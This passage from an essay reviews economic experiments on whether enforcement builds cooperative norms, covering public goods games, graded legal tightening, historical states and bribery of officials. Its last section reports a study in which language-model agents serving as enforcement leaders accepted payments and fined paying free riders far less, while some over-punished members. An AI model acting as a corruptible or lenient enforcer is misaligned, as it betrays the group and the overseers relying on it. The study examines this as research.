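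In a finite population with mutations, this dependence is only temporary. Chance eventually moves the population out of any state, so the long-run averages in Rand and Nowak's tables do not depend on the starting point. But a population can stay in one state for a very long time, and punishment keeps it there longer by helping whichever strategy is already common. Rand and Nowak note that earlier theorists had shown that punishment can stabilise harmful norms as well as useful ones.

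A fixed penalty removes the dependence. In the same example, contributing costs a player 0.42 units however many others contribute, so an authority that took 1 unit from every free rider would make contributing the better choice in any population, even one almost entirely of free riders. This supports the creator view, but only if the authority can still catch each free rider when there are many of them.

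The freedom to opt out can also help a group escape a bad starting point. *The take it or leave it option allows small penalties* combines institutional punishment of free riders with voluntary participation. If the penalties are strong enough to stop free riders from invading a cooperative society, cooperation eventually takes hold regardless of how many cooperators there were at first. Voluntary participation also makes this possible at a much lower cost. The likely reason is the cycle among cooperators, free riders and loners, in which people abandon a failing project and cooperators can then start again among the loners without first having to beat the free riders.

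*Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) models players who can fund institutions that punish free riders, cooperators or both. When players couldn't see which institutions existed, the option to fund ones that punish cooperators reduced cooperation by about 6 percent. When they could see this before deciding whether to contribute, a stable mixture emerged in which about 23 percent of players funded an institution against free riders and the rest cooperated only when such an institution was present. One funder in a group of five was enough to make the others cooperate, so there was cooperation in 73 percent of games.

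Antisocial institutions could not break up this mixture. In García and Traulsen's main example, its members earn 1.3 units each, while someone who funded an antisocial institution instead would earn at most 0.8. Cooperation could also emerge from a population of free riders even when nobody could opt out. Some free riders can come to have a strategy of cooperating if an institution appears. This does not lower their earnings while there is no institution, so such strategies can spread by chance.

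All these ways of recovering from a bad start depend on institutions that work properly. Nguyen and colleagues assume an institution that always acts and cannot die out. García and Traulsen assume that an institution works as intended once someone has funded it, though they acknowledge that corruption could change the result.

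## Can enforcement produce the norms it needs?

In García and Traulsen's model, some free riders start cooperating as soon as somebody funds an institution that punishes free riding. On the creator view, people respond in a similar way, so enforcement can start with few supporters and gain the rest later. Researchers have tested whether reluctant people come to choose sanctions, and whether living under enforcement changes how they behave where there is none.

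### Choosing to live with sanctions

In most experiments, the researchers decide whether players can punish one another. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let the players decide. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) reports that 84 people played 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player joined one of two groups. The members of each group then played a public goods game with one another, each with 20 tokens to keep or contribute.

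In one group, members could then punish or reward one another. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target 1. The other group had neither option. After each round, everyone saw what each player in both groups had done and earned, but not the players' names.

| | Group with sanctions | Group without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of players in round 1 | 36.9% | 63.1% |
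| Average contribution in round 1 | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Average earnings in round 1 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Share of players in round 30 | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Average contribution in round 30 | 19.4 | 0.0 |

Most players chose the group without sanctions at first, and early earnings seemed to justify the choice. In the first round, a free rider earned 49.7 tokens there but only 30.2 in the group with sanctions, where high contributors punished heavily. Free riding in the group without sanctions became more common in the second round, but as contributions collapsed, free riders there earned less and less. From the fifth round onward, they earned less than high contributors in the group with sanctions, and players responded by moving to the group with sanctions.

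When people moved to the group with sanctions, about 80 percent raised their contribution, and 27 percent went straight from contributing nothing to contributing everything. Self-interest can explain the higher contributions, because free riders in that group could expect punishment. But 63 percent of the newcomers also began punishing others immediately, which self-interest can't explain, because they would have earned more by leaving that to others. Gürerk attributes their punishing to conformity with what was already common in the group.

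This is some of the best evidence for the creator view. People who had avoided sanctions and contributed little both obeyed the rule and helped enforce it. With more punishers and fewer free riders, enforcement also cost each punisher less, and high contributors who punished ended up earning less than 2 percent below those who did not.

The evidence from players who left the group with sanctions is less encouraging. About 71 percent of them reduced their contribution, and 17 percent went from contributing everything to contributing nothing. Some probably left to free ride, so they may not be typical. Even so, many players seem to have followed the rule of whichever group they were in and dropped it when they left.

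In Gürerk's later experiments, a group that could only punish did as well as one that could both punish and reward. A group that could only reward started fairly well but then declined, apparently because cooperators used the rewards on one another. In another version, new players learned how an earlier session had turned out before they chose a group. They were less reluctant to join the group with punishment, cooperated fully sooner and lost less to punishment. People may therefore resist enforcement at first partly because they don't foresee its benefits, which information can correct. Researchers have since given language-model agents a similar choice between institutions.

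### Who has to move first

The migration began with a minority who already held the norm. In the first round, 13 percent of all players joined the group with sanctions, contributed at least 15 tokens and punished low contributors. Two more players did the same as soon as they switched groups, so Gürerk puts the share of such people at 15.5 percent or more. This suggests that enforcement needs some people who hold the norm from the start, but far fewer than a majority.

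Such a minority might not succeed everywhere. The thesis comes from the University of Erfurt in Germany, and the players were probably German students. They moved to the group with sanctions once sanctions had made cooperators richer than free riders. In places such as Muscat, Riyadh or Athens, where punishment did not raise contributions, cooperators might never become richer, and players would then have little reason to join a group with sanctions.

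Letting people choose their group might also change the outcome in cities such as Muscat. The students in the sixteen cities could not choose, but the Erfurt players could, and those who chose sanctions in the first round were already more cooperative than the rest. If cooperative people moved first in Muscat too, they might form a group with little antisocial punishment and attract others by their success. But people who enjoy harming others might also prefer the group where they can do so. The outcome depends on who joins first, and an experiment with one participant pool can't show which would happen.

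### Where the inspectors don't look

If enforcement produces norms, its effects should extend to situations without enforcement. *From good institutions to good norms*, by Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand, looked for this effect among Americans recruited online. The first survey asked 707 people how much confidence they had in the police and courts, and had them divide a small sum between themselves and a stranger. People with more confidence gave slightly more, and a second survey of 1,705 people found the same. The correlation was weak, at about 0.08, and causation could run in either direction.

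They therefore ran an experiment with another 516 people, who played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three. Some groups had no enforcement. In the others, the computer inspected each player with a probability of 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent per round, and fined inspected players 1.5 points for every point they had kept. Players contributed 46 percent of their points on average without inspections and 83 percent with them.

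The expected fines were too small to make a purely selfish player contribute anything. Even with a 20 percent chance of inspection, players lost an average of 0.3 points in fines for each point they kept, but lost 0.5 or 0.6 points for each point they contributed, depending on the version of the game. Contributions rose anyway, and by as much with a 5 percent chance of inspection as with a 20 percent chance. The inspections may have mattered mostly because players took them as a sign of what they should do, or because they convinced players that the others would contribute.

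Each player then made two decisions involving new people and no inspections. In one, they chose how much of 1,400 points to give to a stranger. In the other, they chose how much to spend punishing someone who had taken as much as possible from a third person.

Players who had experienced inspections gave strangers 32.4 percent of their points, while the others gave 25.3 percent. They also spent 28.4 percent on punishing the unfair person, compared with 25.6 percent among the others, but this difference was not statistically significant. Stagnaro and colleagues conclude that enforcement taught people a habit of cooperating without changing their idea of what is right. If players had come to see selfishness as violating a norm, they should also have been more willing to punish it.

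That is a lot to infer from a result this imprecise. Given the reported margin of error, the true effect on punishment could be anything from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 11, a range that includes the 7-point increase in giving. The order of the two decisions also mattered. When players made the giving decision first, those who had experienced inspections spent 31.6 percent on punishment, compared with 20.4 percent among the others. The two groups did not differ significantly when the punishment decision came first. Stagnaro and colleagues suggest that people who had just been selfish may have felt hypocritical about punishing selfishness.

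The experiment also left out antisocial punishment. Players could punish only someone who had behaved selfishly, so the results don't show whether living under fair enforcement makes people less likely to punish cooperators.

### Two games at once

In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021) had groups play two identical public goods games at the same time, with enforcement in only one. Enforcement is often partial in everyday life too. For example, a tax authority can easily check wages but has to trust people to report other income.

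In an earlier working paper, Engl and colleagues describe the experiment with students in Maastricht and Zurich. The same four people played both games for 20 rounds, and each person had 20 tokens per game in every round. In the enforced game, anyone who contributed less than the minimum lost all their earnings from that game for the round. In some groups, the minimum was 20 tokens from the start. In others, each member voted for a minimum and the lowest vote applied. These groups started at an average of 7 tokens and were close to 18 by the last five rounds.

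Engl and colleagues later added two more versions to test whether voting itself mattered. In one, groups chose by majority vote between a minimum of 0 and a minimum of 20, and nearly always picked 20. In the other, the researchers imposed a rising minimum that matched the average of the groups that had voted. The table compares all four versions with groups that had no enforcement in either game.

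| Rule in the enforced game | Extra tokens in the enforced game | Extra tokens in the other game |
|---|---|---|
| 20 from the start, imposed | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| Lowest vote, rising over time | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| Majority vote, nearly always 20 | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| Rising over time, imposed | 8.6 | 2.0 |

In the first two versions, the spillover was 30 to 38 percent as large as the direct effect, but it was negligible when groups chose between 0 and 20 by majority vote. Engl and colleagues could not explain why.

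Enforcement in one game did little to make free riders contribute in the other, unenforced game. About 78 percent of decisions in the unenforced game were contributions above zero when the other game had an imposed minimum of 20, compared with 76 percent when neither game had enforcement. The spillover came mainly from larger contributions by people who would have contributed anyway, which fits the amplifier view. Stagnaro and colleagues found the opposite pattern. In their experiment, experience of enforcement led more people to give but did not increase the amount among those who gave. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which result is more typical.

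After the 20 rounds, Engl and colleagues removed the enforcement and had everyone play one round with the same group and then one with strangers. Players from the first two versions expected others to contribute more, and were more willing to match what others gave, than players who had never had enforcement. This was true even with strangers, but only the players who had voted on the minimum actually contributed significantly more to strangers.

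In these comparisons, enforcement mostly preserved the goodwill that players brought with them rather than creating more. All the players had played a single round at the very beginning, before any enforcement. Those who then played under enforcement contributed about as much at the end as they had at the start, while those who played twenty rounds without it contributed less. In the lowest-vote version, however, players under enforcement did become more optimistic about their own group. Stagnaro and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much people gave before their own experiment, so it has a similar limitation in showing whether enforcement raised giving or only preserved it.

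Preserving goodwill is still useful, and the amplifier view doesn't predict that goodwill will outlast the threat of punishment. But it may not last long. Stagnaro and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Falkinger, Fehr, Gächter and Winter-Ebmer in which contributions stayed high for the first few rounds after a sanctioning scheme ended, then fell quite quickly.

### How a strict law loses its informants

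In these experiments, a computer recorded what everyone had done, but real authorities often have to rely on the public to report offences. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) cites a study of workplace fraud in which tips led to 42.2 percent of initial detections and the police to only 2.2 percent. The paper models what happens to this kind of enforcement when a law conflicts with common practice.

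Imagine businesses that cut corners on product quality. Each has a preferred level of corner-cutting and chooses its actual level before meeting a random partner. A mismatch is costly, because two firms with different standards find it hard to make a product together. A business's loss is:

weight on own preference × (own level − preferred level)² + weight on matching × (own level − partner's level)² + any fine

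The two weights add up to 1. Every business is also harmed by other businesses' corner-cutting. The law caps corner-cutting, and if inspectors or a partner expose a business that exceeds the cap, it pays a fine and has to reduce its corner-cutting to the cap.

Only those who obey the law can report a partner, because an investigation would expose the informant's own offences too. The chance of getting caught therefore depends on how many others obey:

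chance of inspection + chance of no inspection × share of people who obey

If inspectors check 10 percent of partnerships, a lone offender among law-abiding people is certain to be caught. If half the population breaks the law, an offender's chance of being caught falls to 55 percent, and if everyone does, it falls to 10 percent. The same law and fine can support either full compliance or widespread law-breaking, depending on what people expect of one another.

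Acemoglu and Jackson add generations to their model to see how a society ends up with one or the other. Each newcomer chooses a level of behaviour and is matched with someone older, who grew up under the previous law and only has to obey that one. If the government suddenly makes the law far stricter, the older partner could report a newcomer who breaks it but would rather not, because forcing the newcomer down to the new cap would leave the two of them badly mismatched. Newcomers foresee this and ignore the law, and having broken it, they cannot report the next generation.

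If the government tightens the law in small steps, each new cap stays close to what older people do, so newcomers lose little by obeying. Their behaviour then becomes the standard for the next generation. The government can reach the same strict law this way without widespread law-breaking at any stage.

#### A numerical illustration

The numbers in this example are invented, and the results follow from the model's payoffs. Corner-cutting runs from 0 to 100, and people's preferred levels are spread evenly across that range. Matching a partner matters nine times as much as following one's own preference, so without a law everyone chooses a level between 45 and 55. The government wants to reduce corner-cutting to 20. It inspects 10 percent of partnerships and charges a fine of 2,000, measured on the same scale as the losses above.

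For each newcomer, the cost of obeying is the square of the distance between the cap and the level they would otherwise choose. If nobody reports them, breaking the law pays when:

0.9 × distance² > 0.1 × 2,000

This is true when the distance is more than about 15 points. The table shows what happens if the government imposes the cap of 20 at once or over four generations.

| | Cap | Level newcomers would otherwise choose | Distance from the cap | Outcome |
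|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change | 20 | 45–55 | 25–35 | Everyone breaks the law |
| Gradual, generation 1 | 41 | 45–55 | 4–14 | Everyone obeys |
| Gradual, generation 2 | 33 | 37–47 | 4–14 | Everyone obeys |
| Gradual, generation 3 | 26 | 30–40 | 4–14 | Everyone obeys |
| Gradual, generation 4 | 20 | 23–33 | 3–13 | Everyone obeys |

Everyone breaks the law at first after the sudden change, but people with low preferred levels soon find it worthwhile to obey, since they can then report older offenders and bring them down to the cap. With a fine of 2,000, about 28 percent of the second generation break the law and nobody in the third does. With a fine of 50, about 63 percent of the second generation break it, and the share eventually settles at around 45 percent. A gradual approach could still achieve full compliance with the smaller fine, but only in much smaller steps.

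### How far the model supports each view

This model gives some support to both views. A law works better where it agrees with existing practice, as the amplifier view predicts, but a patient government can use laws to change that practice. A large enough fine also makes full compliance the only equilibrium, whatever people expect of one another.

Acemoglu and Jackson show that governments can also increase reporting by rewarding informants or offering amnesty to offenders who come forward. In a laboratory experiment in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017), financial rewards made people significantly more likely to report law-breaking. The rewards did little to displace the motives that came from expecting others' approval or disapproval.

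An overly strict law can make other laws harder to enforce. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model with two laws, people who break one cannot report violations of the other. If harsh rules on minor drug offences turn much of a neighbourhood into offenders, the police lose witnesses to gang crime. A moderate second law has the opposite effect, because it gives people another reason to obey the law.

The mechanism matters less where officials can detect offences themselves, which may be why sudden enforcement worked on New York's diplomats. Acemoglu and Jackson also say that civil rights legislation transformed behaviour in the American South, although it conflicted sharply with local practice. Their example of a gradual approach is smoking bans, which governments extended from restaurants and cinemas to shared offices and then to private ones.

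The experiments by Engl and colleagues give limited support to gradual tightening. The spillover to the unenforced game grew when the minimum rose over time, but showed no clear trend when the minimum was 20 from the start. In the last five rounds, the spillover averaged 4.6 tokens in groups with the lowest-vote rule and 3.1 in groups with an imposed minimum of 20. Over all 20 rounds, however, the spillover was at least as large when the minimum was 20 from the start. Participants also had no way to report anyone.

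A "norm" in the model is just the behaviour people expect from others. People may get used to complying without changing what they condemn, so the model is better at explaining how enforcement could change customs than how it could change values.

### Two states that disappeared

Laboratory experiments last an hour or two, which is too short to observe norms that may take generations to form. Historians of institutions can instead compare people who now share the same government but whose ancestors lived under different states. Two studies that made this kind of comparison reached opposite conclusions.

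*The empire is dead, long live the empire!* (Becker, Boeckh and colleagues, 2016) compares people living just inside and just outside the former border of the Habsburg Empire, which had a respected administration and collapsed in 1918. The old border runs through several present-day countries in Eastern Europe, so communities on either side have had the same formal institutions for about a century. The comparison covers only a narrow band around the border, where geography and other conditions should be similar.

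Becker and colleagues found that people on the former Habsburg side of the border trusted the courts and police more and were less likely to have to bribe them. To check that the border itself mattered, the researchers repeated the analysis with imaginary borders and looked for differences that predated Habsburg rule. These checks supported a lasting effect of the empire.

This is good evidence that a well-run state can have lasting effects, but perhaps not on general norms of cooperation. Becker and colleagues also checked their result against trust between ordinary people, because a legacy of good administration should appear mainly in people's dealings with the state. Courts and police forces may also have passed down their own habits. If today's officers on the Habsburg side are more honest because their predecessors were, citizens can trust them without holding different values from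 people across the border.

The Kuba Kingdom, which arose in Central Africa in the early seventeenth century, had courts with juries, a police force, taxes and an unwritten constitution, while its neighbours lived in independent villages and chieftaincies. In *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017) compared people from the kingdom with people from just outside it. Those from the kingdom followed rules less and were more likely to cheat for material gain, the opposite of what we would expect if strong institutions build norms.

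Lowes and colleagues think the Kuba state crowded out people's own sense that they should follow rules. This could happen if parents who can rely on courts and police put less effort into teaching their children honesty. The Kuba case is a serious problem for the creator view, because the kingdom had the kind of formal enforcement that was supposed to produce good norms. It also fits poorly with the amplifier view, since strong institutions and strong norms did not go together.

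The two results can both be true. Becker and colleagues measured how people regard particular public services and whether they pay bribes for them, while Lowes and colleagues measured whether individuals obey rules and cheat. A state that makes its courts trustworthy could also reduce its citizens' need for a conscience of their own. The two states may also have differed in quality, which could matter because citizens may come to share the rules of an administration they respect but learn to evade the rules of one they merely fear. One empire and one kingdom are too few cases to test which explanation is right.

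### When enforcement builds, preserves or weakens norms

Enforcement seems most likely to strengthen norms when it quickly secures high compliance that everyone can see. In Engl and colleagues' games, players met an imposed minimum contribution of 20 in 99.6 percent of decisions and saw one another do so. Conditional cooperators could reasonably conclude that others would contribute, and some of that optimism carried over to strangers. Compliance that nobody notices is unlikely to have this effect. A rule close to current practice is more likely to achieve high compliance, particularly when enforcement depends on reports from the public.

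Punishment can produce high compliance without changing norms. Contributions in Zurich dropped as soon as Fehr and Gächter removed peer punishment, and most people who left the group with sanctions in Gürerk's experiment cut their contributions immediately. In both cases, the players knew that the threat was gone and that the others knew it too. Players who attribute everyone's good behaviour to the threat have no reason to expect that behaviour to continue without it.

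Penalties can weaken norms by changing how people understand an obligation. Stagnaro and colleagues cite an Israeli daycare centre that began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw the fine as the price of a service. The inspections in Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment did not reduce giving in this way, possibly because the threat was mild. They suggest testing whether harsher penalties would undo the inspections' benefit.

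If a government uses severe fines to get people to contribute to a public good, citizens may also infer that few people contribute willingly. Bénabou and Tirole (2025) analyse how laws convey such information in *Laws and Norms*, and conclude that the law should be softer when it signals how willing people are to contribute.

People may also stop enforcing norms themselves once an institution does it for them. Stagnaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Romaniuc and others in which players punished one another less after experiencing institutional punishment. This would do little harm while the institution lasts, and it might even help where people often punish cooperators. It becomes serious if the institution fails and people no longer discipline free riders on their own, which is one possible interpretation of the Kuba's history.

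The laboratory evidence on spillovers comes from the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland, where most people already disapprove of free riding and antisocial punishment is rare. It shows that enforcement can protect, and sometimes extend, the goodwill people there already have. To test whether enforcement can also produce goodwill where it is scarce, researchers could run Engl and colleagues' experiment in cities such as Muscat or Samara and then let players punish a cooperator.

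## Enforcers who can be bribed, human and artificial

In the experiments on spillovers, the computer checked what players had done, and players could not bribe it. Real authorities consist of people, and increasingly of AI agents, with interests of their own. The usual remedy for antisocial punishment is to have an authority do the punishing, but some of the forest leaders in Ethiopia punished indiscriminately, and an authority may also take bribes. If free riders can pay to avoid punishment, a society may still need good norms, though perhaps only among its enforcers.

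### The bribery game

Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, describes bribery as cooperation between two people that undermines cooperation in a larger group. He and three colleagues had published an experiment on this idea, the bribery game, in 2017. Their 274 participants, recruited in Canada and aged 21 on average, played in groups of four to seven. In each round, every player had 10 points to keep or contribute, and the computer picked one player at random as leader. The leader could punish other members using a fixed tax that everyone had paid. Leaders could not keep unspent tax, so they lost nothing by punishing.

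In the ordinary game, the leader could punish a member or do nothing. In the bribery game, members could also offer the leader some of their points, and the leader had to choose between accepting a member's offer, punishing that member and doing nothing. An accepted bribe therefore guaranteed protection from punishment. Contributions were 25 percent lower when bribery was possible, a drop of about 1.4 points per player in each round.

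A selfish leader gains more from bribes than from other players' contributions. Each contributed point returned 0.3 points to every player in some groups and 0.6 in others. Suppose the leader of a five-person group can use the threat of punishment to get one more point out of each of the other four. If they contribute these points, the leader receives 1.2 or 2.4 points, depending on the return. If they hand the points over as bribes, the leader receives all 4. The group as a whole gains 2 or 8 points from the contributions and nothing from the bribes. The same conflict between the leader's interest and the group's exists in every public goods game, because a contributed point always returns less than one point to any single player.

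A leader with more power can therefore extract more. Muthukrishna and colleagues let some leaders impose three times as much punishment per point of tax. These leaders had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe, and members offered them larger bribes. Stronger leaders raised contributions slightly when bribery was impossible but lowered them when it was possible.

Leaders in the experiment behaved less selfishly than they could have. In Muthukrishna and colleagues' mathematical model, a selfish leader punishes people for offering too small a bribe and ignores what they contribute, but the leaders in the experiment also punished low contributors. The researchers think the leaders brought this norm with them from everyday life. If so, the institution kept working as well as it did partly because of the enforcers' norms.

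### Who takes bribes

If honest enforcement depends on the enforcer's norms, leaders who grew up in more corrupt societies should accept more bribes. Muthukrishna and colleagues could test this because many of their Canadian participants were immigrants or the children of immigrants. They scored each person by the average level of perceived corruption in the countries where that person had lived. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher had 22 percent higher odds of accepting a bribe.

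This evidence is weak because the margin of error runs from 1 to 44 percent, and the link appeared only when the researchers also accounted for the countries each person's family came from. By contrast, leaders whose families came from more corrupt countries had lower odds of accepting bribes, by 35 percent for each standard deviation increase in corruption. People who leave a corrupt country may dislike corruption more than those who stay, or their children may be reacting against a stereotype. Neither score clearly predicted how much ordinary members contributed or offered.

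*Conditional bribery* reports an experiment across 18 nations that casts more doubt on the idea that each person has a fixed level of corruption. Whether participants offered or accepted a bribe depended more on the other person's nationality than on their own. They offered more bribes to people from countries with a reputation for bribery, but their expectations about who would accept were wrong. According to the University of Cologne's *Biases about bribery in certain countries facilitate corruption*, participants expected 42 percent of Americans in the role of official to accept a bribe, but 56 percent did. They expected 47 percent of Russians to accept, but only 33 percent did.

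Dishonest enforcers may also damage the norms of the people they oversee. In *Corrupt third parties undermine trust and prosocial behaviour between people* (Spadaro, Molho and colleagues, 2022), participants watched someone report a series of dice rolls, which paid only when they matched another player's. Some saw ten matches in ten rolls, an obvious sign of cheating, and others saw only one match. The person they had watched then became the punisher in a game between the participant and a stranger. Participants with a cheating punisher trusted the stranger less, although the stranger had done nothing wrong, and people who trusted less also cooperated less. The difference in trust was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Part of it may come from seeing anybody cheat, because the first experiment found no clear difference in trust between people with an honest punisher and people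 who had watched a cheat but had a different, unknown punisher.

### Protecting people who contribute

Corrupt countries usually have other problems, which makes it hard to tell how much damage bribery does by itself. *Cooperation, Bribery, and the Rule of Law* (Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.965 between countries' scores for control of corruption and for rule of law. Hardly any country has a lot of bribery and strong legal protection, or little bribery and weak legal protection, so comparing countries can't separate the effects of the two. An experiment can create all four combinations of high or low bribery and strong or weak legal protection, and assign people from the same society to each.

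Freidin and colleagues studied bribery in an experiment with 244 students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina. Each group had three citizens and one official, who kept these roles for 20 rounds. Citizens had 20 points to keep or contribute, and everyone then received another 5 points. Where the rules allowed bribery, citizens could offer these 5 points to the official, who could not punish anyone whose offer they had accepted. Punishing someone cost the official 2 points, however large the fine.

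The other difference between the conditions was a limit on fines. In half of the groups, the official could take no more than the citizen had held back, so someone who contributed everything could not be fined. In the other half, the official could take everything a citizen had earned in the contribution stage, even from a full contributor. Freidin and colleagues treat this limit as a simple version of the rule of law, a narrower meaning of the term than in the country index.

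Contributions averaged 9.9 points in groups where the rules protected contributors and officials could not be bribed. They were about 3.9 points lower where bribery was possible and contributors had no protection, which left officials with unlimited power. Allowing bribery alone or removing protection alone did not significantly change average contributions.

The fines show what went wrong when the two problems were both present. The table shows average fines in the groups where bribery was possible, calculated from the researchers' estimates. High contributors are those who gave at least their group's average.

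| Citizen | Fine with protection | Fine without protection |
|---|---|---|
| Low contributor, no bribe offered | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Low contributor, bribe offered | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| High contributor, no bribe offered | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| High contributor, bribe offered | 0.5 | 0.2 |

When the rules protected high contributors, a citizen could avoid most punishment by either contributing or paying a bribe. Without that protection, high contributors had to bribe the official as well. They offered bribes 56 percent of the time without protection, compared with 33 percent with it. Low contributors offered bribes about three-quarters of the time in both conditions.

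Economists distinguish between collusive bribery, in which a guilty person pays to escape a deserved penalty, and harassment bribery, in which an official threatens an innocent person with an undeserved one. In this experiment, only harassment bribery reduced cooperation. It resembles antisocial punishment in that contributors get punished, but the official's motive is money. Some officials, though, may have fined high contributors to make them give even more. The citizens seem to have understood these fines as demands for bribes. After a fine, unprotected high contributors became more likely to offer a bribe and hardly raised their contributions, while protected ones contributed more.

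All the participants came from one university, so differences in civic norms cannot explain why some groups did so much worse than others. Changing a rule was enough to produce the gap, as the creator view would predict. But a computer enforced the limit on fines, so no official could break it. To protect its citizens from officials, a country needs courts that will overrule those officials, and judges can take bribes too. The experiment shows that such protection is valuable, but not how a corrupt society could establish it.

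There are also reasons to doubt that collusive bribery is harmless. With protection, citizens who paid bribes contributed about 4 points less than people in groups without bribery, and those who paid none contributed about 3.5 points more. The average therefore hid a division between honest citizens and free riders who benefited from their contributions. Contributions also fell by 0.15 to 0.19 points a round over the 20 rounds in both conditions with bribery, but did not decline significantly in those without it. With more rounds, protected groups might have suffered too. Each condition had only 15 or 16 groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, though the researchers' earlier pilot sessions had not found one either.

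A few officials refused bribes and then imposed fines about 6 points higher on the low contributors who had offered them than on those who had offered nothing. But refusals were rare, and protection through the rules did not depend on finding such officials.

### Paying an AI leader

Developers who put many AI agents to work together may have too many interactions to supervise, and one solution is to have another agent enforce the rules. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) adapted the bribery game to test such enforcers. They ran 4,320 games, each with five players based on the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Every player received 10 points in each of a game's 15 rounds. Each contributed point returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to every player, depending on the game.

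One agent was leader throughout and could fine the others, up to a limit, at no cost to itself. In some games, members could also send points to one another or to the leader. An AI leader could accept a payment and still fine the sender, so any leniency towards members who paid was its own choice. In the human game, the rules protected any member whose bribe was accepted.

Baltaji and Varshney told every agent to maximise its own earnings. They gave some leaders no other goal, told others to maximise the group's earnings as well, and told a third set to put the group first if the two goals conflicted. The table shows the average fines that Luna leaders imposed on members who contributed nothing, in games where payments were private.

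| Leader's objective | Free riders who offered nothing | Free riders who offered a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Own and group earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Group earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

If each contributed point returns 0.5 to every player, a member who contributes all 10 points loses 5. Under a leader who cares only about its own earnings, a free rider who pays the leader nothing can expect to lose 7.7 points, so contributing is better, provided the leader doesn't fine contributors. But a free rider who pays the leader 1 point loses about 2.8 in total, the smallest loss of the three. Telling leaders to put the group first did not remove this advantage, since they still fined paying free riders 70 percent less than others.

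Luna members responded to how leaders treated them. Free riders who offered a payment and escaped a fine kept paying and free riding in 75 to 83 percent of cases. When a leader declined an offer, the member contributed 1.2 to 2.9 points more in the next round.

The table shows average group earnings per round when payments, if allowed, were private. A group earns 50 points if nobody contributes and the leader fines nobody. If everyone contributes everything, it earns an average of 125 points across the three returns. In the last column, one member is a scripted free rider that contributes nothing and offers the leader 1 point every round.

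| Model and leader's objective | No payments | Payments allowed | Payments and scripted free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, own earnings | 92.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 |
| Luna, own and group earnings | 84.8 | 79.7 | 66.7 |
| Luna, group earnings first | 97.2 | 91.8 | 74.7 |
| Haiku, own earnings | 83.3 | 73.7 | 60.7 |
| Haiku, own and group earnings | 75.1 | 72.4 | 60.2 |
| Haiku, group earnings first | 65.6 | 63.2 | 61.5 |

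Allowing payments significantly reduced earnings in all three kinds of Luna group, by 5.5 to 8.4 percent. Bribery is probably only part of the reason. When payments were private, Luna members offered the leader only about 0.05 points a round on average. The smallest possible offer was 1 point, so they made offers in at most about one turn in twenty. Even if every offer had replaced a full contribution, that would explain less than half of the fall in contributions under leaders who cared only about their own earnings. Baltaji and Varshney present leniency as a possible mechanism and do not claim to have proved it. Simply having another use for the points may also have changed what the agents did.

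In Haiku groups, members hardly ever offered payments, and leaders tended to impose heavier fines on those who did. Yet earnings fell by 11.5 percent when payments were possible and the leader had only a personal objective. These leaders imposed 26 percent more in fines, including on members who had offered nothing, while members contributed 16 percent less. Under the payoff rules, lower contributions account for roughly three-fifths of the lost earnings and fines for most of the rest. Baltaji and Varshney conclude that the leaders punished more than the resulting cooperation was worth. The leaders may also have imposed more fines because members had started to contribute less.

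An incorruptible enforcer can therefore still do harm, and a well-meaning one can also get poor results. Even without payments, Haiku groups earned least when the leader was told to put the group first. Their members contributed 2.1 points, compared with 6.2 under leaders with a personal objective. Leaders told to put the group first may have been too reluctant to fine anyone. A selfish leader who cannot take payments has good reason to punish free riders, because fines cost the leader nothing and the leader shares in what others contribute. The rules can then largely take the place of norms, but payments separate the leader's interests from the group's.

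### Transparency as a remedy

A common response to corruption is to make everyone's behaviour public. Muthukrishna and colleagues tested two versions. With partial transparency, players saw how much the leader had contributed. With full transparency, they also saw each member's contribution and bribe, without names, and how the leader had responded. The table shows the effects on contributions in standard deviations. The last two columns compare each form of transparency with the bribery game without transparency.

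| Return from the project and strength of leader | Allowing bribery | Adding partial transparency | Adding full transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low return, weak leader | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Low return, strong leader | −0.53 | −0.01 | +0.47 |
| High return, weak leader | −0.39 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| High return, strong leader | −0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 |

Full transparency helped in three of the four settings, and it undid nearly all of the damage from bribery where the return was low and the leader strong. The experiment's best-known finding, that transparency can backfire, held only for partial transparency where returns were low and leaders weak, and the effect was small. Forcing leaders to contribute everything they had did more harm in that setting (−0.25) but helped in the others. The researchers warn against reading much into that result, because the leader's own contribution makes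 up a large part of the total in a small group.

Muthukrishna's explanation is that transparency shows people what others do, which discourages bribery only if they already disapprove of it. Otherwise they learn that everyone pays, and how much. This explanation seems to apply the amplifier view to information. In this experiment, however, whether transparency worked depended on the leader's power and the return from the project. Norms should have been similar on average across the four settings, because the researchers assigned groups to them at random. The researchers conclude that poor countries should strengthen their institutions while fighting corruption, since powerful leaders did the most damage without transparency and benefited the group most with it.

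Transparency helped the AI groups less. In Baltaji and Varshney's version, every agent could see the others' past contributions, their offers to the leader, whether the leader had accepted and what fines it had imposed. The table shows how this changed group earnings when payments were possible. Changes in brackets were not statistically significant.

| Model and leader's objective | Without scripted free rider | With scripted free rider |
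|---|---|---|
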